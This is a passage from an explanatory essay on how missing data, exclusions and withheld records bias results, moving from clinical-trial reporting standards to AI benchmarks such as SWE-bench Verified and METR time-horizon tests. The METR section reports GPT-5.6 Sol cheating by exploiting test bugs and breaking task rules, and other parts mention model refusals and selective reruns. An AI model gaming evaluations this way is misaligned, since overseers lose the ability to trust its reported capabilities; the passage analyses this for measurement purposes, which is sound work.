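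Accepting restricted access answers this objection only for studies that can arrange it. The Six Cities reanalysis took three years and needed an institute, an expert panel and a large team. Few studies will receive that much attention, and researchers may have no money to prepare the records from their old studies. Regulators would do better to pay for independent access to the few studies on which a regulation depends than to give less weight to every study that lacks it.

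President Trump raised the issue again on 23 May 2025 with an executive order, *Restoring Gold Standard Science*. It requires federal agencies to publish the data, analyses and models behind scientific information likely to have a substantial effect on important policies. The requirement covers only information "within the agency's possession", so it would not force Harvard to publish records that only Harvard holds. It also has exceptions for personal data, confidential business information and national security.

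Unlike the 2021 rule, the order does not tell agencies to give less consideration to studies with private data. But it lists data transparency among the factors they should consider when weighing evidence, so an agency could discount such studies case by case. An appointee in each agency oversees alleged violations. FABBS's *Executive Order ‘Restoring Gold Standard Science’* (2025), from a federation of behavioural and brain science societies, objects that this lets a political appointee decide when scientific findings need correcting, and points out that the order does nothing to prevent political interference before findings are released.

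Later disputes over fine particles have mostly been about other things. KIOS's *The EPA is changing how it considers the costs and benefits* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the EPA stopped putting a dollar value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone, arguing that the estimates were too uncertain. Mondaq's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026) points out that the agency would still estimate emission reductions, and that the Clean Air Act does not require it to weigh costs against health benefits in dollars.

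In June 2026, a federal appeals court upheld the stricter annual limit on fine particles that the EPA set in 2024 (Jones, 2026, *EPA Air Standards and Public Health Risks*). In August, business groups and 25 states asked the Supreme Court to review that decision. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Urges Supreme Court Review of EPA's Air Rule* (2026) objects mainly that the agency bypassed a review process that Congress required. Neither this objection nor the reason the EPA gave in January concerned access to individual records.

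### Controlled access to clinical trials

Permanent organisations now offer outsiders access to the records of many clinical trials. Vivli is a non-profit platform that holds records from trials by companies, universities and other funders. The Yale University Open Data Access (YODA) Project handles requests for records of trials run by Johnson & Johnson, among others. Researchers submit a plan, and reviewers decide whether it has a scientific purpose. If the plan is approved, the researchers sign an agreement not to identify patients and usually analyse the records on a secure server, from which they can export only their results.

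How outsiders get access to records affects what they can find. The team that reanalysed Study 329, the trial of paroxetine in adolescents, had to read the patients' original forms through a remote desktop, which made the work very slow. Records on such platforms also usually have dates and rare characteristics altered or removed to protect patients, which makes invented data harder to detect.

YODA's first project checked published claims about a protein that Medtronic sold and surgeons used to make bones in the spine fuse. Critics had accused researchers with ties to the company of understating the protein's harms. In 2011, Medtronic agreed to give Yale its trial data and pay for independent reviews. Yale chose two university teams, one in England and one in Oregon, to work separately. In 2013, both reported that the protein had little or no clinical advantage over a bone graft.

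Most people who request trial data want to answer new questions, though, and journals may have little interest in publishing a paper that confirms an old result. A trial listed on Vivli or YODA may therefore never have been verified, even though its sponsor was willing to let someone try on the platform's terms.

### What makes an outside check informative

A favourable report from an outsider is reassuring only if the outsider would probably have found and reported a serious problem. Suppose that 10% of studies are unsound, that sound studies always pass, and that a careful checker with full records detects 80% of the unsound ones. The table compares this checker with weaker arrangements, using assumed rates throughout.

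| Check | Unsound studies that pass | Chance that a study that passes is unsound |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 10% |
| Full records, everything reported | 20% | 2% |
| Full records, but the study's owner hires three checkers and publishes only a favourable report | 49% | 5% |
| Full records, but the checker keeps quiet about half the unsound studies detected | 60% | 6% |
| Summary tables only, which reveal 10% of unsound studies | 90% | 9% |

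The 49% figure depends on the three checkers missing problems independently. If they tended to miss the same ones, the figure would be closer to 20%.

A checker who hopes for more work from a study's owner may keep quiet about a problem. The Health Effects Institute reduced this risk by not letting Harvard choose the checkers and by taking its own funding from both regulators and industry. Complete neutrality is probably impossible, since people who know enough to check a study often have opinions about it. The institute did not automatically reject panel members who had spoken publicly about the new pollution limit, and a panel with mixed opinions is probably better than one whose members have never thought about the subject.

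Checkers also need access to whatever could reveal the suspected problem. A clean data file would have been enough to repeat the Six Cities calculation, but checkers needed the questionnaires and death certificates to confirm that the file described real people. In the Surgisphere case, the client contracts might have been the most useful documents. A report on an outside check should therefore list what the checkers asked for and did not get, because "an independent expert reviewed the data" could mean anything from a few hours with a spreadsheet to two years of work in an archive.

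Outside reviewers' freedom to publish matters most when the result is unwelcome. The Health Effects Institute committed to publishing before anyone knew what Krewski would find, and it printed the original researchers' comments in the same volume. Data owners can reasonably ask to see a report first and remove information that identifies patients, but if they can also delay it indefinitely or edit its conclusions, readers will see only the checks that went well. The same concerns apply when an AI developer lets outsiders review a safety report that the public can read only in part.

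## What trials and epidemiological studies must disclose

Few studies will ever have their records independently checked, so readers usually depend on what the paper reports. Medicine has detailed checklists of what papers should include. CONSORT covers randomised trials, STROBE (Strengthening the Reporting of Observational Studies in Epidemiology) covers observational studies, and RECORD adds items for observational studies that use existing records, such as hospital bills or disease registries. Many journals expect authors to follow these checklists, and readers can use them to work out what a paper has left out. The checklists are not laws and do not tell researchers how to run a study.

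### What a trial report should contain

The 2025 version of CONSORT has 30 items. These are the most useful ones for a reader who is worried about exclusions or withheld data:

| Item | What authors should report |
|---|---|
| 4 | Where and how others can get the individual records, a guide to the variables and the analysis code |
| 21b | Who is in each analysis, and in which group |
| 21c | How they handled missing data |
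| 22a | How many people in each group they randomised, how many received the intended treatment, and how many they analysed for the main outcome |
| 22b | Losses and exclusions after randomisation in each group, with reasons |
| 26 | For every main and secondary outcome, how many people in each group had data and how many were in the analysis |

*CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) lists items 4, 21b and 21c as new and item 26 as completely revised. Trials published before 2025 may therefore lack some of this information even if they followed the rules of the time.

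Item 26 is especially useful because its two numbers can differ in either direction. Suppose the researchers randomised 500 people to one group:

| People with data | People in the analysis | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 470 | 470 | The researchers analysed only the people whose outcomes they knew |
| 470 | 500 | They estimated the 30 missing outcomes |
| 490 | 470 | They left out 20 people whose outcomes they knew |

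The last row is the most worrying, because the researchers could have reported the result with those 20 people included. Even matching numbers don't prove that no results were discarded, since researchers who estimated ten outcomes and discarded ten others would also report 470 and 470.

A label such as "modified intention-to-treat" does not satisfy item 21b on its own. One of the model passages in Hopewell and colleagues' longer guide uses that term, although the guide advises against it. The passage is still a good model because it specifies who was left out: patients found ineligible after randomisation, those who withdrew and would not let the researchers use their earlier data, and those who did not have measurements at both the start and 36 weeks.

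Under item 21c, authors should report how much data is missing from each group and why, how the people with missing outcomes compare with the rest, and how the result changes under other assumptions. In one of the guide's examples, researchers in a trial of hip treatments tested how the result would change if the missing patients had scored up to 9 points worse than the statistical model predicted. The guide is much less favourable to "last observation carried forward", which fills in a missing final result with the patient's last known one. For example, a patient who felt better in week 2 and then stopped attending would still be counted as feeling better in week 12.

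The dates in item 23a can also reveal missing cases. Authors should give the follow-up period for harms as well as for benefits. Doing so would have exposed the different cut-off dates in the VIGOR trial of rofecoxib. Authors have often left such dates out. Hopewell and colleagues cite a review of 132 reports in cancer journals, most of them not randomised trials, in which 104 gave recruitment dates but only 32 gave the date follow-up ended.

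### Reading a flow diagram line by line

A flow diagram shows how many people were in each group at each stage of a trial. This one is for another made-up trial of a heart drug:

| Line | Drug | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised | 500 | 500 |
| Did not receive the assigned treatment | 6 | 4 |
| Lost to follow-up | 15 | 14 |
| Excluded because they had never had heart disease | 3 | 2 |
| Analysed for the main outcome | 462 | 484 |

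The number analysed should equal the first line minus the third and fourth. The second line should not reduce it, because intention-to-treat analysis keeps people who never took their assigned treatment. In the placebo group, 500 − 14 − 2 = 484, which matches the last line. In the drug group, 500 − 15 − 3 = 482, but the researchers analysed only 462, so 20 people are unaccounted for. Even if the researchers had also removed the six who never took the drug, 14 would still be unexplained.

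This could be a typing error, and the results table may show whether it is. If the table gives the drug group's heart attacks out of 482 people, the diagram is probably wrong. If it gives them out of 462, the analysis left out the 20 people, and a reader can calculate how much they could have changed the result.

Researchers could hide the exclusion better by removing the 20 people before the first line and reporting that they had randomised 480 people to the drug. Every subtraction would then be correct. To detect the exclusion, a reader would need another source for the number randomised, such as the trial's registry entry, or a clue in the group sizes. If a computer assigned each person separately with equal odds, groups of 480 and 500 would not be suspicious, because chance produces a gap at least that large about half the time. But many trials assign people in blocks of, for example,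 four, with two people from each block going to each group. If the whole trial used a single list of such blocks, the groups could never differ by more than two people. The CONSORT guidelines call for trial reports to state the block size, so a reader can check this.

Some trials disclose such exclusions. *Development and validation of a clinical prediction model for patient-reported pain*, which used data from KAT, a British trial of knee replacements, reports that 2,374 of 4,070 potentially eligible patients agreed to take part and were randomised. Of these, 22 had entered by mistake and were later excluded, leaving 2,352. The numbers add up, but a reader would also want to know how many of the 22 came from each group.

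Later papers that describe a trial often omit these details. *Group sequential designs in pragmatic trials* summarises TOPKAT, which compared total and partial knee replacement. The trial randomised 528 people and analysed 231 in one group and 233 in the other after five years. Readers can work out that 64 people (12%) are missing, but must consult the trial's own report to find out why.

### Studies built from existing records

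STROBE has similar items for observational studies. *The REporting of studies Conducted using Observational Routinely-collected health Data (RECORD) Statement* (Benchimol, Smeeth and colleagues, 2015) lists them beside the additional RECORD items. Under STROBE, authors should report the number of people at each stage, from those potentially eligible to those analysed, and explain why people did not take part. They need only consider including a flow diagram. They should also explain how they dealt with missing data (item 12c) and give the number of people with missing data for each variable of interest (item 14b).

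Item 14b matters because a little missing data in each variable can exclude many people from an analysis. Suppose a study adjusts for ten characteristics, such as smoking and weight, and each is missing for 3% of people. If the gaps are unrelated and the researchers analyse only people with complete records, they keep 0.97^10, or 74%, of the sample. They may never describe the other 26% as excluded, since no single variable was missing for many people.

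The larger problem is that a flow diagram can start counting after people have already been excluded. In a trial, randomisation creates a list of participants before anyone knows their outcomes, so every later removal leaves a gap in that list. A cohort built from existing records has no such list. It is whatever a database search returns, and the outcomes are often already in the database. The researcher can run a search, look at the result, change the search and run it again. The paper has to report only the last search, and its flow diagram will add up even if earlier searches included other people.

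Suppose a database contains 10,000 people who started a new drug and 10,000 who started an old one, and 200 in each group died within two years. A researcher includes only people who collected at least two prescriptions, to be sure they were taking the drug. This removes 1,000 people from each group. But doctors had tended to try the new drug on patients who were already very ill, and some of these died before they could collect a second prescription. The requirement therefore removes 60 deaths from the new drug's group and only 20 from the old drug's. The paper reports 140 deaths among 9,000 people on the new drug and 180 among 9,000 on the old one, a relative risk of 0.78 (p = 0.02). If the flow diagram begins with "18,000 people with at least two prescriptions", readers cannot tell that 2,000 people were excluded.

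In a trial of the same drugs, those 2,000 people would have been on the list from the start. A dishonest trialist could still falsify the list, but the cohort researcher could produce this result without falsifying anything.

RECORD fills part of this gap. Under item 13.1, authors should describe in detail how they selected people, including any filtering by data quality, data availability or linkage between databases. Under item 6.1, they should list the codes or rules they used to find people. These rules can exclude many patients. One of Benchimol and colleagues' examples is a Canadian cohort of people with inflammatory bowel disease. A child who had had a camera examination of the bowel counted as having the disease only after four outpatient contacts or two hospital stays for it within three years. Without the examination, the child needed seven contacts or three stays. A child with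 mild disease who saw a doctor twice would be left out, and a flow diagram that started with the cohort would not show the omission. The researchers had good reason to use strict rules, because they kept out children who did not have the disease, and had tested how well the rules worked.

Item 12.1 covers the investigators' access to the database. Researchers may receive only an extract that a company or health service has already filtered, and they may not know about those exclusions. A full answer to this item would have been valuable in the Surgisphere study of hydroxychloroquine.

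Authors can follow every RECORD item and still leave out the searches they tried and abandoned. Benchimol and colleagues advise them to disclose whether they formed their hypotheses before or after analysing the data, and whether they wrote a protocol that others can read. A protocol helps most if they published it before they had access to the outcomes, but this is hard to prove when the database has existed for years. *The reporting of studies conducted using observational routinely collected health data statement* (Langan, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018) extended RECORD to drug studies, where choices like the two-prescription rule are common.

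### Reporting the data and sharing them

These checklists require authors to report on data sharing, but not to share data. CONSORT's item 4 covers where and how outsiders can get the records, and authors can satisfy it by explaining that the records are unavailable. Peng, Lyu and Peng (2025), in *Improving research transparency*, interpret the item to mean that authors who do not plan to share should say so and explain why. Hopewell and colleagues add that the reasons should be sensible and ethical, but a checklist cannot enforce that. In one of their examples of good reporting, anyone who wants the data has to apply to an author, and the trial's own chief investigator has to agree.

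STROBE has no item on data access. RECORD adds one (item 22.1), under which authors should explain how to get any supplementary material, such as the protocol, raw data or programming code.

The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose members include the leading general medical journals, has required a data-sharing statement in reports of clinical trials since July 2018. Authors must state whether they will share individual records, which ones, when, with whom and for what purposes. The committee's examples of acceptable statements include a refusal to share any data. For trials that began enrolling in 2019 or later, researchers must also include a sharing plan in the trial's registry entry, so readers can at least see whether the plan changed after the results were known.

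Funders can demand more, because they can withhold money. Hopewell and colleagues name the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Research and the Gates Foundation among those that now require researchers to share data. But the requirements have exceptions. Since 2023, the NIH has required applicants to submit and follow a plan for managing and sharing their data, but applicants can use the plan to justify limits on sharing for legal, ethical or technical reasons.

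The European Medicines Agency, which assesses new medicines for the European Union, publishes clinical study reports that companies submit to it. These reports describe a trial in far more detail than a journal article and can run to thousands of pages. The agency began publishing them in 2016, suspended most publication in 2018 while it moved from London to Amsterdam, and resumed in 2023, starting with medicines that contained new active substances. Companies can propose removing commercially confidential passages and must protect patients' identities.

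These reports are also summaries, though very long ones. Under international guidance, companies attach a list of every patient they left out of the analysis of a drug's benefits, with the reason, but the agency does not publish these lists. It planned to publish individual records in a second phase of the policy but has not carried out that phase. A reader of a published report can therefore often learn what the exclusion rules were and how many patients they removed, but cannot redo the analysis with those patients included.

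### How well researchers follow the rules

The best evidence that CONSORT improves reporting comes from a review by Cochrane, an international organisation that reviews medical evidence. According to Hopewell and colleagues, the review covered 50 evaluations of 16,604 trials and compared journals that endorsed CONSORT with those that did not. Trials in the endorsing journals reported 25 of 27 checklist items more completely.

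This does not prove that endorsement caused the improvement. Journals that endorse CONSORT may have more staff, stricter editors or better authors, and might have published fuller reports anyway. The review also dates from 2012, so it did not measure compliance with the items that CONSORT added in 2025, including the one on data sharing.

Better reporting does not reduce the amount of missing data. Hopewell and colleagues cite a review of trials in four leading medical journals, in which the median trial had no outcome for about 9% of participants. In trials of palliative care, where many patients are dying, an estimated 23% of the data for the main outcome was missing.

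Reporting of studies that use existing records has been weak. *The reporting of studies using routinely collected health data was often insufficient* examined a random sample of these studies published in 2012, before the RECORD reporting guidelines existed. The finding therefore explains why researchers wanted new guidelines, but does not show whether RECORD improved reporting.

*Breaking the silence of sharing data in medical research* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) examined 313,990 studies on the American trial registry from 2000 to 2023. Only 10.3% of lead investigators stated an intention to share individual records. Studies registered after 2018 were 1.6 times as likely to state this intention as earlier ones. That increase coincides with the journal editors' rule on sharing plans, but the rule evidently did not lead most researchers to share.

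Few medical papers make their data public. *Rates and predictors of data and code sharing* (Hamilton, Fraser and colleagues, 2021) set out a plan to combine the many separate surveys of the subject. In results published in the *BMJ* in 2023, the researchers estimated that 8% of medical papers from 2016 to 2021 declared their data public, but only 2% had actually made them public. Declarations had become more common over time, but the researchers found no such increase in actual sharing.

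Journal policies may increase data sharing if they require more than a statement. *How often do cancer researchers make their data and code available* found that authors in the most cited journals had 4.5 times the odds of sharing data, compared with authors in journals with no citation ranking. The difference was no longer statistically significant after adjustment for sharing policies. This is consistent with policies mattering more than prestige, but the 95% interval for the 4.5 figure ran from 1.09 to 20.87, so the study could not measure either effect precisely.

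### How reviewers rate what is missing

People who combine trials in a systematic review have to decide how much to trust each one. Many use RoB 2, Cochrane's tool for assessing the risk of bias in a trial's result. It covers randomisation, departures from the intended treatment, missing outcomes, measurement of the outcome and selective reporting. For missing outcomes, the reviewer works through up to four questions:

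1. Did the researchers have outcomes for all, or nearly all, of the people they randomised? If so, the risk of bias is low.
2. If not, is there evidence that the missing outcomes did not bias the result? If so, the risk is low.
3. If there is no such evidence, could an outcome be missing because of what it was? If not, the risk is low.
4. If it could, is this likely to have happened? If not, the rating is "some concerns". If it is likely, or the reviewer cannot tell, the risk is high.

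For a measurement such as blood pressure, data from 95% of participants will often count as "nearly all". For a yes-or-no outcome, the test is whether the events greatly outnumber the people with missing data. The COVID STEROID 2 trial would do well, since 337 people died and only 14 in its intention-to-treat population had no outcome. ENABLE, the breast cancer trial, would do worse because it lacked quality-of-life results for about a fifth of its patients. Without evidence that the missing results did not matter, a reviewer would have to choose between "some concerns" and high risk.

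A report that does not disclose how many outcomes are missing will usually be rated at high risk of bias. This gives authors a reason to disclose the number, at least when it is small.

RoB 2 covers deliberate exclusions mainly in its section on departures from the intended treatment. Under its guidance, researchers may remove ineligible people if eligibility could not be confirmed until after randomisation and the assigned group could not have influenced the decision, but they may not remove eligible people. By this standard, the Anturane investigators should not have excluded patients for failing to take their pills.

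Researchers can get a better RoB 2 rating by hiding exclusions than by reporting them. Their trial may be rated poor if they openly remove 20 eligible patients, but good if they delete those patients from the first line of the flow diagram. An RoB 2 rating depends on the published numbers being true, so reviewers need to check those numbers first.

INSPECT-SR, a tool for judging whether a trial's data can be trusted, includes several such checks. Reviewers consider whether the group sizes are plausible for the method of assignment, whether the numbers of participants are consistent, and whether the paper agrees with the trial's registration. They also check whether implausibly many or few participants were lost to follow-up. Wilkinson's *Developing a tool for detecting problematic RCTs in health systematic reviews* mentions a review in which three of 27 trials, all by one investigator, seemed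 implausible because they had huge effects and no dropouts. But complete data can be genuine, especially when a trial is short and the patients stay in hospital.

A "yes" to any check means a possible problem. Reviewers decide how serious it is without a fixed scoring rule, then rate the trial as having no, some or serious concerns. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend excluding trials with serious concerns from the review, and running the analysis with and without those that have some concerns. The knee trial that analysed 100 of its 379 patients would fail the check for consistent numbers, but the cause may be a simple mistake in a caption, so a reviewer should ask the authors before rating the trial as having serious concerns.

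In tests, 40 users took a median of 45 minutes to assess a trial, and 37 of them thought their judgements were reasonable. This shows the tool is practical, but the users' own opinion is weak evidence that the judgements were correct. Different reviewers could also reach different ratings from the same answers, so Wilkinson and colleagues want two people to assess each trial independently and then agree on a rating.

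INSPECT-SR does not need individual records, so reviewers can use it for most trials, but this limits what they can find. Wilkinson reports that 41 of the 117 checks on an early list required such records. A version for reviewers who have the records is in development.

Some reviewers already treat trials differently depending on whether the authors shared their data. *Oral misoprostol (PGE1) vs vaginal dinoprostone (PGE2) for labor induction* compared two drugs for starting labour. Its reviewers asked for individual records and assessed the trials whose records they did not receive with a separate checklist called TRACT, which covers matters such as dropout rates, the timing of the trial and the plausibility of its results. They contacted authors about doubtful points before deciding whether to trust each trial. The reviewers admit that their cut-off score was arbitrary, but the approach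 is fairer than rejecting every trial without records and safer than accepting them all.

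## Tasks and runs left out of AI evaluation scores

AI developers sometimes leave tasks out of an evaluation because the tasks will not run on their computers. The best-documented example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks that developers used as a standard measure of coding ability from 2024 until early 2026. Each task is a real problem from one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the code and a description of the problem, and must change the code so that it passes tests the model has not seen.

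### Tasks that would not run

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 with a score of 74.9%. In the notes to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025), the company disclosed that it had omitted 23 tasks that could not run on its infrastructure, and it listed all 23. The score therefore covers 477 tasks, of which GPT-5 solved about 357. Worst-case bounds work here just as they do for missing patients. If GPT-5 would have failed all 23 omitted tasks, its score on the full 500 would be about 71%, and if it would have solved them all, about 76%. (The 74.9% is probably an average over several attempts, since a single attempt at each of 477 tasks gives 74.8% for 357 solved and 75.1% for 358.)

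Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, which describes how that research group runs the test, gives the number of tasks that three organisations used:

| Who ran the test | Tasks used | Tasks left out | Width of the possible range for all 500 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, for GPT-5 | 477 | 23 | 4.6 |
| Epoch AI | 484 | 16 | 3.2 |
| Anthropic, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 489 | 11 | 2.2 |

The 16 tasks that Epoch AI left out failed mostly because they needed network access or incompatible versions of other software. Leaving them out probably changes scores by much less than 3.2 points. Epoch found that excluding them would change GPT-5 Mini's score on a public leaderboard only from 59.9% to 59.8%, and that models had solved 11 of the 16 in at least one run elsewhere.

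The effect seems to have been larger for GPT-5. A month after the launch, OpenAI's *Introducing upgrades to Codex* (2025) announced that the company had fixed its infrastructure and now used all 500 tasks. Neowin's *OpenAI releases GPT‑5-Codex, a new GPT-5 model optimized for agentic coding* gives GPT-5's new score as 72.8%. If nothing else changed, GPT-5 solved only about seven of the 23 restored tasks, or 30%. But scores vary from run to run, and OpenAI may have changed other parts of its setup.

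The Decoder reported that the new model, GPT-5-Codex, scored 74.5% on all 500 tasks. Readers comparing this with GPT-5's launch score of 74.9% would have thought the new model slightly worse. But GPT-5's score on the same 500 tasks was about two points lower than its launch score, so the new model was 1.7 points better.

OpenAI handled the omission well in other respects. It disclosed how many tasks it left out, which ones and why, so outsiders could run the missing 23 themselves. It also tested its older model, o3, on the same 477 tasks, so the comparison between those two models was fair. o3 scored 69.1%.

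### Faulty tasks found among the failures

Some tasks run but are unfair. For example, the hidden tests may require a function name that the task description never mentions. OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified to remove such tasks from an older test, SWE-bench. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), 93 software developers screened 1,699 SWE-bench tasks. Three people reviewed each task, and OpenAI rejected it if any of them found a serious problem. This removed 68.3% of the tasks, and GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% to 33.2%.

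OpenAI compared tasks that the reviewers thought would take a developer equally long, to check whether scores had risen just because hard tasks were removed. Scores had risen within those groups too, so the reviewers had evidently removed many tasks that were close to impossible. They had also removed some that GPT-4o could solve. If it had failed every rejected task, its score would have risen to about 50%. The smaller actual rise implies that it solved roughly 8% of the rejected tasks, assuming that the final 500 are typical of those the reviewers accepted. OpenAI acknowledges that the screening was probably overzealous, but the reviewers judged tasks by their descriptions and tests, so they had little opportunity to favour a particular model.

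For its next audit, described in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI chose the 138 tasks that o3 did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 82 (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests were too strict about how the model solved the problem, in 26 they checked for things the description had not asked for, and seven had other faults.

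The 59% is a share of the 138 audited tasks, not of the whole benchmark. The 82 flawed tasks are 16.4% of all 500, still well above the 5–10% that Epoch had once estimated. The audit did not cover the other 362 tasks. Some of those may have tests so lax that wrong solutions pass, and an audit of failures would never find them.

Deleting flawed tasks only from those a model failed would raise its score even if the flaws made no difference. Suppose a model solves 350 of 500 tasks (70%), and a tenth of all tasks have a harmless flaw, such as a spelling mistake in the description. The model will have solved about 35 of these 50 flawed tasks and failed about 15.

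| Flawed tasks deleted | Solved | Tasks left | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 350 | 500 | 70.0% |
| Those among the model's failures | 350 | 485 | 72.2% |
| All of them | 315 | 450 | 70.0% |

If a second model also solved 70% of the tasks, but its failures were unrelated to the 15 tasks the evaluators deleted, its score would stay at about 70%. The audited model would then look two points better, even though both models solved the same share of the original tasks.

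OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified instead of publishing a corrected score. It advised other developers to stop too, partly because some of the tasks and solutions had been in models' training data. Every model it tested could reproduce details of some of these tasks and solutions from memory.

Scores have since gone higher than the audit suggests they should. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) lists Claude Opus 5 first at 97.0% as of 1 September 2026, followed by two models at 96.4% and 96.2%. If Vals AI used all 500 tasks, Claude Opus 5 failed only 15, so it passed at least 67 of the 82 that OpenAI's engineers considered extremely difficult or impossible. Either the engineers were too pessimistic or the model had an advantage from training. OpenAI thought training had given an advantage to its own GPT-5.2, which had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost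 impossible.

Vals AI no longer runs the benchmark on new models because scores are so close to the maximum, and Epoch labels it "Flawed". The gap between first and second place on Vals AI's list is three tasks, far fewer than OpenAI or Epoch once left out of their scores.

### Runs in which the model cheated

In June 2026, METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two hours. In January 2026, METR tried to correct the misreading that this means the model can work alone for two hours. To estimate the horizon, METR fits a curve to show how the success rate declines as tasks get longer, and finds the task length at which the rate falls to 50%.

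GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. Cheating here means exploiting bugs in the test or breaking the rules of a task instead of solving it as intended. METR calculated the result in three ways:

| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | How long are the tasks it completes within the rules? |
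| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | How long would they be if it never tried to cheat? |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given | How long are the tasks it can pass by any means? |

These three options measure different things. The first is METR's usual choice, and it suits someone who wants to use the model's work and would have to reject anything produced by cheating. But it may understate the model's ability, because the model might have solved some of the tasks it cheated on honestly. The third would interest someone worried about models defeating automatic checks, but it is a poor measure of programming ability.

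The middle figure depends on a strong assumption, even though it looks like a neutral compromise. It is accurate only if, on tasks of the same length, the model would have succeeded without cheating as often in the runs where it cheated as in the others. If the model cheats mainly when it is stuck, discarding those runs removes likely failures and makes the estimated horizon too long.

Discarding runs also made the estimate much less precise. It left METR with no data for several of the long tasks it most needed. When a model succeeds at nearly every short task, those results show little about the task length at which its success rate will fall to 50%. Even before the exclusions, only five of METR's 228 tasks were designed to take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder.

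A made-up example shows how unstable this can get. Suppose a model succeeds in 90% of its runs on four-hour tasks and has only ten runs on 16-hour tasks. With a standard logistic curve, the odds of success fall by the same factor each time the length of the task doubles, so the horizon follows from those two success rates:

| Successes in ten runs on 16-hour tasks | Estimated 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
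| 6 | 22 hours |
| 7 | 38 hours |
| 8 | 171 hours |
| 9 | No limit, because the curve is flat |

One more success out of ten can more than quadruple the estimate. The top of METR's interval is 11,400 hours, over five years of full-time work, mostly because so little data remained. METR did not consider any of the three estimates robust. It judged from other test scores and the general trend that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication.

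All three estimates also depend on METR having caught the cheating, because any cheating run it missed counted as a success in each of them. METR adds that the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so another evaluator might get quite different figures for the same model.

The rule for counting cheating had already affected a comparison between models. GPT-5.4's time horizon was about 5.7 hours when cheating counted as failure and about 13 hours when it counted as success, according to gentic.news. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, so GPT-5.4 was far behind it under the first rule and slightly ahead under the second.

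Leaving out whole tasks can matter just as much. METR warned in March 2026 that its results were becoming more sensitive to analysis choices as models neared the limits of its tasks. About 15% of the tasks are public. According to 4o4 AI's summary of the March post, excluding them cuts Claude Opus 4.6's horizon by 40% but barely changes most models' results.

METR also leaves out some human runs when it estimates how long each task takes. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* explains that METR averaged the times of successful attempts only, although people could give up on a task and METR mostly stopped them after eight hours. Suppose two people finish a task in three and five hours, and a third, who would have needed 12, is stopped at eight. METR would record the task as four hours long, when the average for all three would have been 6.7. This would make models'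 time horizons look shorter than they are, at least when compared with everyone who attempted the tasks.

### Timeouts, refusals and crashes

Evaluators usually limit how long a model can work or how much it can spend, so they have to decide what to do with unfinished runs. nilenso's *Reference Tables* cover two models' runs on SWE-Bench Pro, which OpenAI recommended as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified. The last row below is calculated from the counts in those tables.

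| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks attempted | 730 | 730 |
| Submitted normally | 643 | 438 |
| Submitted, with an error such as a timeout | 75 | 185 |
| Never submitted | 12 | 107 |
| Solved | 319 | 265 |
| Score on all tasks | 43.7% | 36.3% |
| Score without the unsubmitted runs | 44.4% | 42.5% |

Leaving out the unsubmitted runs shrinks the gap between the models from 7.4 points to 1.9. A company that would use the models under the same limits should prefer the score on all tasks, because it can't use a fix that was never submitted. The score on submitted runs alone would be fairer if the testing software had prevented GPT-5 from submitting. But if GPT-5 ran out of time mostly on tasks it was going to fail anyway, that score overstates its ability. The counts alone do not show which of these happened.

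Epoch avoids the problem in its own tests by making a model submit whatever it has when it reaches the limit and scoring that work like any other. It also sets the limits high enough that models have reached them only when something went badly wrong, such as a model getting stuck in a loop.

Refusals need different treatment because they may have nothing to do with ability. Suppose an agent refuses 10% of its attempts, as one did in the AI Security Institute's hacking exercises, and passes 45% of all attempts. It then passes 50% of those it does not refuse. An ordinary user would get the 45% success rate, while 50% is closer to what someone could achieve after getting past the agent's safeguards. Even the 50% figure may be inaccurate, because the model may refuse the hardest or most dangerous exercises more often. Testing a version of the model that does not refuse would be better. OpenAI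 gave METR a "railfree" version of GPT-5.6 Sol alongside the final one, presumably for this reason.

If evaluators do not report refusals separately, readers can only guess whether a model refused a task or was unable to do it. *How to game the METR plot* points out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed all six METR tasks in the range from two to four hours. Most were hacking challenges, and the author suspects that Anthropic had made the model cautious about hacking. That may be right, but the failures could also be bad luck, since a model with a 30% chance of solving each task would still fail all six about 12% of the time.

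Evaluators who repeat crashed runs need to repeat all of them and define a crash without looking at the score. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of passing each task. If its developer blames half of the failures on technical problems and reruns only those, the score rises to 72%. Each rerun might look justified on its own, since an agent's failures often involve an error message.

### Model variants missing from leaderboards

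A developer can also test many versions of a model and publish only the best result. On Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena and then Arena, visitors type a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site converts the votes into scores and ranks the models. On the usual scale, a model with a 100-point lead would win about 64% of votes against its rival, and one with an 11-point lead just under 52%.

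In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that some companies had privately tested many model variants on the site. From January to March 2025, they identified 27 from Meta, shortly before it released Llama 4, ten from Google, and none from academic laboratories. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes with these companies and has its own models on the leaderboard.

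Choosing the best of several scores is misleading even if the variants are identical, because chance makes some scores too high. Singh and colleagues tested this by submitting two identical copies of a Cohere model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

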